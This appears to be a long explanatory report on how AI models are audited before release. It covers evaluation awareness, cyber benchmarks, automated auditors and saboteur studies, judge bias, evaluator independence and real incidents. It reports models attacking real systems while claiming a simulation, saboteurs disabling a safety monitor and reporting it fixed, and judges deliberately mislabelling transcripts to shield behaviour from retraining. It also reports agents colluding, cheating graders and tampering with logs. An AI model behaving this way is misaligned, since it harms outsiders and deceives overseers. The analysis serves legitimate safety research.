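The argument for realism is that a model can't behave well only in tests if it can't recognise them. On this view, each clue researchers remove makes good behaviour harder to fake, and the win rate measures how far the tests still fall short of realism. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* avoids much of the staging by testing a new model on real conversations with a recently released one, with identifying details removed. The auditor doesn't have to invent a user, but new kinds of situation will be rare, as in any sample of past use.

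Sceptics point out that tests of potentially dangerous models have to be safe. Testers will let an agent think it is transferring millions of dollars, but they won't let it move the money. A sufficiently capable model could behave well until it has evidence that only a real deployment could provide. If it could be certain in just 1% of real situations that it was not in a test, and misbehaved only in those, an audit could have a perfect win rate of 50% and still miss the misbehaviour.

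The sceptics also doubt that researchers can measure their progress. A model could hide its awareness of being tested by not mentioning its suspicions and deliberately failing to pick out audits. Critique refinement also depends on honest advice from the model being tested. Researchers might therefore remove clues until measured awareness reaches zero and wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognises tests.

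There is little sign that current models are so calculating. Some mistakenly treat real situations as tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. The model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

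Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the target says it thinks it is in a simulation. A developer who dismissed such cases as play-acting would have ignored the behaviour that led to the real attack.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because it can result from either better training or greater awareness of the test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the incident, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which of the two was the reason.

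Developers could also aim for what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, where a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published constitution. If developers achieved it, a model's awareness of being tested would no longer matter. They can look for failures by changing whether the target believes it is in a test and checking whether its behaviour changes, as peralice did. Passing shows only that the model ignores that particular hint, and it may still respond to others.

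Comparisons with real use, like those of Hsu and Arnesen, don't require knowing what the model believes. They come too late to prevent harm from the first release and can't measure behaviour too rare to have happened yet, but they are the only direct check on whether a developer's tests predict what its models do. More realistic audits are useful because they uncover behaviour that cruder ones miss, as they did with Sonnet 4.6, but present win rates are too low to support a claim that the target didn't know it was being tested.

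### Tests of hacking without the usual defences

Tests of how well models attack software often leave out defences that would be present in real use. Anthropic's Firefox benchmark, described by Help Net Security, gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

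Every attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, so the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. Anthropic had also removed protections from Firefox, including the sandbox, which keeps code from a web page from taking over the rest of the computer. A real attacker would usually need a further flaw to escape the sandbox. If that step worked one time in ten, a 72% success rate would become about 7%. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either success rate, because both models faced the same conditions.

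The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one where taking over a company's network takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and an average of 22 across all 10. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

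Even weak defences could matter in such a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end (0.95³²). A model that knew about the defenders might work more quietly, so nobody can calculate its success rate against a defended network from its rate against an undefended one. The range may also have understated the model's ability, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on computation. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

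Auditing a codebase without its usual defences, such as a sandbox, affects how severe a flaw appears more than whether the flaw is real. The faulty code is there either way, but a sandbox may prevent anyone from using it to do harm.

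## How automated auditors are themselves tested

Nearly every model audit described so far used one model to run the test and another to score it. Before relying on the results, a developer needs to know how many flaws those models miss and whether they report what they find.

### The regress argument

According to one argument, extra models can't settle this, however many there are:

1. An auditor that is a language model may share the target's failings, because the two learned from much of the same text or because one developer trained both in similar ways.
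2. A second model that checks the auditor may share those failings too, and so may a third.
3. Adding models is therefore never enough, by itself, to show that an audit is trustworthy.

An incident from 2026 shows that the second premise is a practical concern. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly and wrongly stating in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the incident because they treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

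Two models may share failings, but if their failings are mostly different, each will catch some of the other's mistakes. Asking another model whether the failings differ doesn't settle the question, because that model may share them too. Extra models can therefore improve an audit, but people need evidence other than a model's judgment to know that they have.

Testers can try the auditor on cases with known answers, confirm its findings by running code, have people read a sample of the transcripts, or use models from several developers. The first two methods avoid the regress of models checking models, because the evidence comes from whoever planted the flaw or from the program itself, as when it crashes. Human readers also avoid it, unless a model chooses what they read. Using several developers' models is the weakest method on its own, because it helps only if the models make different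 mistakes, and testers need known answers to measure that.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) proposed these games as a way to test audits. The target model's hidden goal was to do whatever earns high ratings from reward models, the separate models that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. The target was able to state this goal, but the researchers had trained it not to. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

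Even if the four teams were equally skilled and equipped, three wins in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Running more games with people is hard because few have the necessary expertise and nobody can play twice once they know the answer. The target also took a lot of work to make. Marks estimates in the discussion below *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that it took 8 to 12 person-months, though another of similar quality might now take 1.5 to 3.

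Agents remove the first two obstacles, because researchers can start any number of them from the same point with no memory of earlier games. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three such agents.

| Agent | What it does | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | examines one model in depth, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data | the hidden-goal game described above | won 13% of games alone and 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
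| Evaluation builder | writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | whether its test can tell models with the behaviour from models without it | succeeded in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | holds hundreds of conversations at once, looking for anything worrying | ten planted behaviours | found seven |

The investigator's main weakness was fixating on its early hypotheses. Pooling the work of several investigators helped, but choosing the right answer is harder than producing it. If ten independent investigators each had a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten answers was right.

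A failed search by such an agent is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal of this kind. If the pooled investigators, which would find the goal 42% of the time, find nothing, that chance falls only to about 6%.

Some of these results depended on help that many auditors lack. The investigator needed interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data to win, and outsiders who can only chat with a model have neither. The red-teaming agent found the seven behaviours by producing many possibly worrying transcripts for a person to review. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it used to test it, so 42% may overstate how often it would win with an unfamiliar model.

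### AuditBench

To test auditors on more than one hidden goal, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

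Without this second round of training, Sheshadri and colleagues got confessions on about 51% of test prompts from models trained on documents and about 9% from those trained on conversations. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model, which had the correct answer, judged whether any guess matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

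| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| a helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| results from Petri audits of the target | 30.9% |
| a tool that altered the target's internal states to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse at finding planted behaviours. With Petri's results, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it worked alone, but it found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of these agents asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents working alone almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved. The "honesty"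 tool also misled agents, by making targets admit to faults they didn't have.

How the researchers trained the target mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer choosing tools based on results from the easy targets would badly overestimate the tools, and nobody knows which kind of target is closer to a model that developed a flaw by accident.

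AuditBench's scoring is generous in that a run counts as a success if one guess in ten is right, even if the other nine are false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to find one. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds a flaw it has been told to find, but not how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

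Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other models, so a hostile Claude model could undermine the development of its successors. The company has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this. Its study *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether those audits would catch a model that undermined its successors' development. The test also included sound models.

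To train a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code. They instructed a model to commit this kind of sabotage, collected its replies, removed the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained the Sonnet version on what was left. The resulting model sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers without being told to.

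| Model | Extra training | Did its average audit scores stand out? | Human auditor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | none | no | benign |
| Benign | documents based on a version of Claude's constitution | no | benign |
| Saboteur | subtle sabotage in coding and in answers to questions | no | saboteur |
| Saboteur | subtle sabotage in coding, and documents giving a motive for it | no | saboteur |
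| Saboteur | blatant sabotage in coding | yes | saboteur |

Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited the models with the same settings as a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, so he could read only a few of the transcripts.

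Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. He could not rule out sabotage by the benign models, partly because one of them had filed a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. In a real audit, the team would have investigated further.

Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But three saboteur models are too few to establish a detection rate. A method that caught 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20.

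In one of the transcripts Bowman had, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the code so that the monitor no longer checked for deception or self-preservation, then reported the problem as fixed. In another, a saboteur correctly refused an unauthorised request to release a model outside the company, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might build trust for later. A judge that scored only its actions could have marked this transcript as good behaviour.

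### How summaries and averages lost the evidence

Without Bowman, the auditing agent identified only the blatant saboteur. It had found incriminating behaviour in the other two models, and nearly always flagged it in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts. But it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into average scores and one written report per model.

An average score can hide rare sabotage. For example, if 2,090 transcripts average 2 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour and ten transcripts showing sabotage each score 10, the average for all 2,100 is 2.04. A second model with no sabotage could easily have a higher average if it were slightly more erratic.

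Something like this happened in the study, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The written reports had a similar problem. Many transcripts showed vague misbehaviour, and the agent left the few clear cases of sabotage out of its overall summary. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. One of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour, which has no obvious connection with sabotage.

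If the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5, the averages alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. The agent's result of one in three may therefore understate how well it would do when auditing models that usually behave well. For an erratic model, though, a low or ordinary average is weak evidence about whether the worst transcripts contain sabotage.

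Bowman's success also depended on the judge, the model that scored the transcripts. He read the transcripts it had scored as most worrying, so he would probably never have seen the sabotage if the judge had given it low scores. The study supports using human readers to check how an agent summarises its evidence, but gives much less support for using them to check whether a judge has missed evidence.

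### Planted and natural flaws

The saboteurs were easier to catch than a dangerous model might be. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide their sabotage from an audit, for example by behaving well whenever they recognised one. Some of the sabotage also spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. A model that just did slightly worse work than it could would leave no single incriminating transcript. Auditors would have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their agents do effectively.

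Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones in ways that make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model. In *Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks argues that researchers should judge auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's results in auditing games, but warns that relying only on planted flaws could produce tools that work only on planted flaws. He suggests adding released models whose flaws users later discovered, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people. However, a newer auditor's training data may include descriptions of those flaws, so it could succeed partly by recalling them.

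One commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* would hesitate to trust a model that had passed an audit, even if the auditor had found every planted flaw in tests. The commenter worries that a capable model might work against its auditors and exploit whatever they can't see. Planted flaws test an auditor on problems that designers know how to create, so these tests can't fully resolve this concern.

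Automated auditors have had mixed results finding flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found unexpected behaviour in Claude Opus 4 before its release, including a tendency to drift into blissful spiritual language. But Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in Mythos 5's attack and three other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. The auditors had little chance to see it, because Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

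The search for further incidents was also an automated audit. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out a batch that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Because it found the known incidents, the result is more credible than if it had found nothing. But Claude was reviewing its own behavior, and four cases can't show how often it would miss a different kind of incident.

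### How much judges favour their own family

A judge might prefer models from its own family, meaning models that the same developer built in a similar way. Researchers have measured this mostly outside audits. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers to ordinary prompts. No judge rated its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

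| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

To measure how much a judge favours its own model family, we can compare its ratings of that family's answers with other judges' ratings of them. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased. If we instead measure how much each judge prefers its own family to the others, the Qwen judge favours its family by 16 points and the Yi judge doesn't favour its family at all, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

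Familiar style seems to explain much of the preference. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports results consistent with this explanation. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

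Other studies found little or no favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of it, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. Bias seems to depend on the task and the judge, and the figures above are a poor guide to how large it is in audits for deception or sabotage.

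Averaging scores from judges built by different developers reduces favouritism but does not remove it. If one of three judges adds 7.5 points to the score of a model from its own family, that model's average rises by 2.5 points, while a model whose developer has no judge on the panel gets no such increase. When Anthropic used Petri to compare models in January 2026, it averaged scores from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judges, so those three developers' models may have had a small advantage, though nobody has shown that they did.

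### Judges that protect behaviour they approve of

Lynch and colleagues found a more serious problem, in which judges gave labels that they identified as wrong in their own reasoning. The researchers first noticed this during ordinary audits, when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge mislabelled transcripts of Claude models stopping or delaying experiments that would distress fictional AI systems.

To study this, researchers chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned mass surveillance and others experiments on AI distress. The judge only had to label whether Claude had followed the instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers then varied what they told the judge about how the label would be used.

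When told that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was only 16.7% when the consequence was reversed, so that the wrong label would discourage the behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% with the same reversal. The transcripts and the question were the same each time, so the difference must come from the stated consequence.

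A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its calls then produced no usable label, mostly because it declined to judge. In an audit, a missing label is much better than a false one because people can see that it is missing. When the researchers kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline, Claude judges chose that option most of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

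The researchers also changed Petri so that the auditor itself had to label the target at the end. When the correct label would have trained the refusal away, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong one in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven, and GPT-5.4 in none. In one of these runs, Opus 4.6 accurately reported the refusal, then labelled the target compliant. Anyone reading the report would have noticed the contradiction, but it would not show up in a pipeline that collected only labels.

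These results are some of the best evidence for using models from different developers. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1% when given the original definition and the consequence that misled the Claude judges, so either would have exposed most of the false labels. This doesn't show that those models are more honest in general, because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important and had not searched as hard for issues that might sway other developers' models. Every target was also a Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether the judges would have protected the same refusals by a competitor's model.

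Lynch and colleagues describe how such failures could combine. A research agent might sabotage a training run it objects to, and a judge that shares the objection might not report it. They observed sabotage and false labelling in separate simulations, but not together. The idea that an auditor would cover up for a dangerous model in a real pre-release audit therefore remains a conjecture, though parts of it have evidence.

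### Testing auditors of code

Auditors of code are easier to test than auditors of models because software has many known, naturally occurring flaws. Each time a project fixes a flaw, testers get two nearly identical versions of the code, one with the flaw and one without. Testing on both can reveal an auditor that does well only by flagging nearly everything, as it did with the detector in *Recall Without Discrimination*. AuditBench can't reveal this weakness in the same way because it includes no models without flaws.

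| | Auditing code | Auditing models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural flaws with known answers | many fixed flaws, with code from before and after the fix | a few behaviours that people discovered after release |
| Planting a flaw | edit a program | train a model, and often train it again not to confess |
| Confirming a finding | often possible by running the program | a person or model compares the finding with the answer |
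| Extra findings | may be real flaws that nobody planted | may be real quirks of the original model |

An auditor may have read about old flaws in training. Planted flaws avoid this problem but may be unlike those that programmers introduce by accident. The finalists in DARPA's contest together found 86% of the planted flaws, while AuditBench's best rate was 58%. Comparing the two is unfair to the model auditors, because DARPA combined the results of seven teams' systems and AuditBench scored each run of one small model separately.

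Running code answers the regress argument only for the flaws an auditor reports. If a proof of concept crashes the program, the error is real, even if the auditor and the model reviewing its work share the same failings. But running code can't reveal a flaw that both models overlook, because neither will have produced a proof of concept for it.

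## Who oversees the organisations that run the audits

In the saboteur study, Anthropic planted the flaws, built the auditing tool and employed the person who read the transcripts, so readers have to trust the company at every step. Outsiders can take over some of those steps, but the audit may still not be independent in other respects.

### Four kinds of independence

| Independence of | What outsiders control | How a developer can still shape the result |
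|---|---|---|
| The tool | the software, test scenarios and scoring guide | by supplying the models that act as auditor and judge |
| The people | who does the work and who pays them | by choosing which outsiders to invite |
| The data | which models, records and dates to examine | by limiting access or redacting the findings |
| The decision | what happens after the audit | by releasing the model anyway |

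Petri is at least partly independent of AI developers. Anthropic gave the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that no AI laboratory would control it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. But the institute still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the developer decides whether to release it.

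Anthropic has also used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' ownership of Petri changes little in those assessments, because Anthropic's staff choose the data, read the results and make the decision. In the saboteur study, they used an internal version of the tool. Whoever runs Petri, its auditor and judge are usually models from the large developers, which Meridian Labs doesn't control.

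In Anthropic's audits of open-source code, Anthropic's models search for flaws, and the company chooses which findings to send to the outside firms it has engaged. But the maintainers decide whether to fix anything, and they can reject a finding that both Anthropic and the firm consider serious.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

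METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

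An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Once it fails, Anthropic will need stronger evidence about misalignment, because METR found the existing kind inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

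METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. In its February report, the company argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

For the August edition, METR saw a private version of the same section and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact unpublished information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing information mattered to the conclusions, so that readers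 can judge how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six people now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto publication.

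Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

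Anthropic states a narrower test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This test does not rule out friendships. METR's critical reviews are some evidence that its ties have not kept it quiet about problems. But METR still lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority, because its powers come from an agreement with the company it examines.

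Even a fully independent auditor needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. More access would help METR investigate that possibility, but there would still be no agreed standard for judging the answer.

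### Sealed findings in the disclosure ledger

Code auditors have good reason to keep findings secret, since the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But secrecy also lets them change a finding afterwards. Anthropic guards against this with *hash commitments* in its public ledger.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string. Anthropic uses the function as follows:

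1. It records the finding in a document with a fixed format. The document includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far and a hash of the proof of concept.
2. It calculates the document's hash with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and publishes only the hash and a date.
3. After it has reported the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the finding's status and severity ratings to the ledger.
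4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document. Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

Anthropic would need two documents with the same hash to swap one version for another undetected. Finding such a pair with the best known general method would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts, far more than any computer could make. For example, if Claude rated a flaw critical and an outside firm later called it low, Anthropic could not change Claude's rating in the sealed document and still match the original hash.

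A match doesn't show that the finding is true, because a mistaken report can be hashed too. It doesn't prove the date either, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure only that a hash existed by the time somebody saved a copy of the ledger.

The ledger also cannot show how often the models were wrong. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, all for findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, so it may omit candidate findings that reviewers rejected at the start.

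Anthropic can also edit a finding after sealing it and before revealing it, so the published document may be a later version than the one first sealed. The edited version gets a new hash and a new entry, and the old entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Because Anthropic never removes a hash, outsiders can count the withdrawals, but they can't read the withdrawn versions.

### Withheld data and counts that did not match

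In an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public only selected successes. They called for independent auditing, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academic researchers. Anthropic had published its dashboard and ledger by June, but in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) still found "something fishy about the data" because maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust.

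The maintainers' workload can explain the low number of fixes, and publishing details of unfixed flaws would be dangerous. The request for overall figures is harder to dismiss, because attackers could not use a false alarm rate for unreviewed findings. But the missing data also weakens Schneier's own case. In the same post, Schneier states flatly that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws, and one reader replied that nobody could know this without the data.

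In June, VulnCheck's Garrity noticed that the ledger left out the only numbered flaw in Anthropic's original announcement, a vulnerability in FreeBSD. Ten findings were also still sealed after the 90-day deadline for publication. In a later check, Garrity found inconsistencies between Anthropic's pages.

| What Anthropic counted | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws | 421 on the dashboard | 202 in the main ledger |
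| CVE records | 82 in the main ledger | 70 in the separate CVE list |
| GitHub advisories | 77 in the main ledger | 49 in the separate advisory list |

Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. According to Anthropic's November page, the separate lists leave out records that the issuing authority has not yet published, which may be a simpler explanation for the last two mismatches. The mismatch in fixed flaws is still unexplained and had grown by November.

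Anthropic has corrected some of the record, and the FreeBSD flaw now appears on the page. In November the company lowered three totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, mainly to remove duplicates. It also keeps a wrong patch date visible, marked as corrected. Anthropic doesn't mention VulnCheck in its notes on these changes, so the changes may not be responses to VulnCheck's criticism.

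Garrity could find these problems because Anthropic had published overlapping counts. An outsider cannot cross-check a figure that appears in only one place, such as the number of candidates.

### When an audit causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to work separately in sealed environments, but about 1,200 of them shared information on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

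According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. The test had therefore given them both a motive and an opportunity for the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

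The investigators were independent but had limited data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had asked for the investigation and decided that the incident ended on 13 July. The period the investigators examined did not include 19 July, when, by OpenAI's own account, five agents built on the others' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

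A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR also wants more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators need to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. With only the transcripts of the attack, investigators can describe what the agents did but can't easily find out which part of their training led to it.

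OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth case in August, which the first search had missed, while gathering transcripts for outside review by METR.

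All four cases involved tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Using an outside partner had made the tests more independent of Anthropic but had not made them safer.

These incidents changed how OpenAI and Anthropic work. Cotra writes that they have each reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

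In October, Anthropic reported less severe cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction to reach protected data
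- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and described the impact as minimal.

Unlike the July incidents, many of these cases arose in routine work such as searching the web or filling in forms. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says that Claude usually worked around an obstacle when it could not finish the task as instructed. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

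Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring are adequate. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. After release, a model will have access to real websites, and it may submit a sensitive form on one even if it did not do so on an imitation during testing.

### What the law requires

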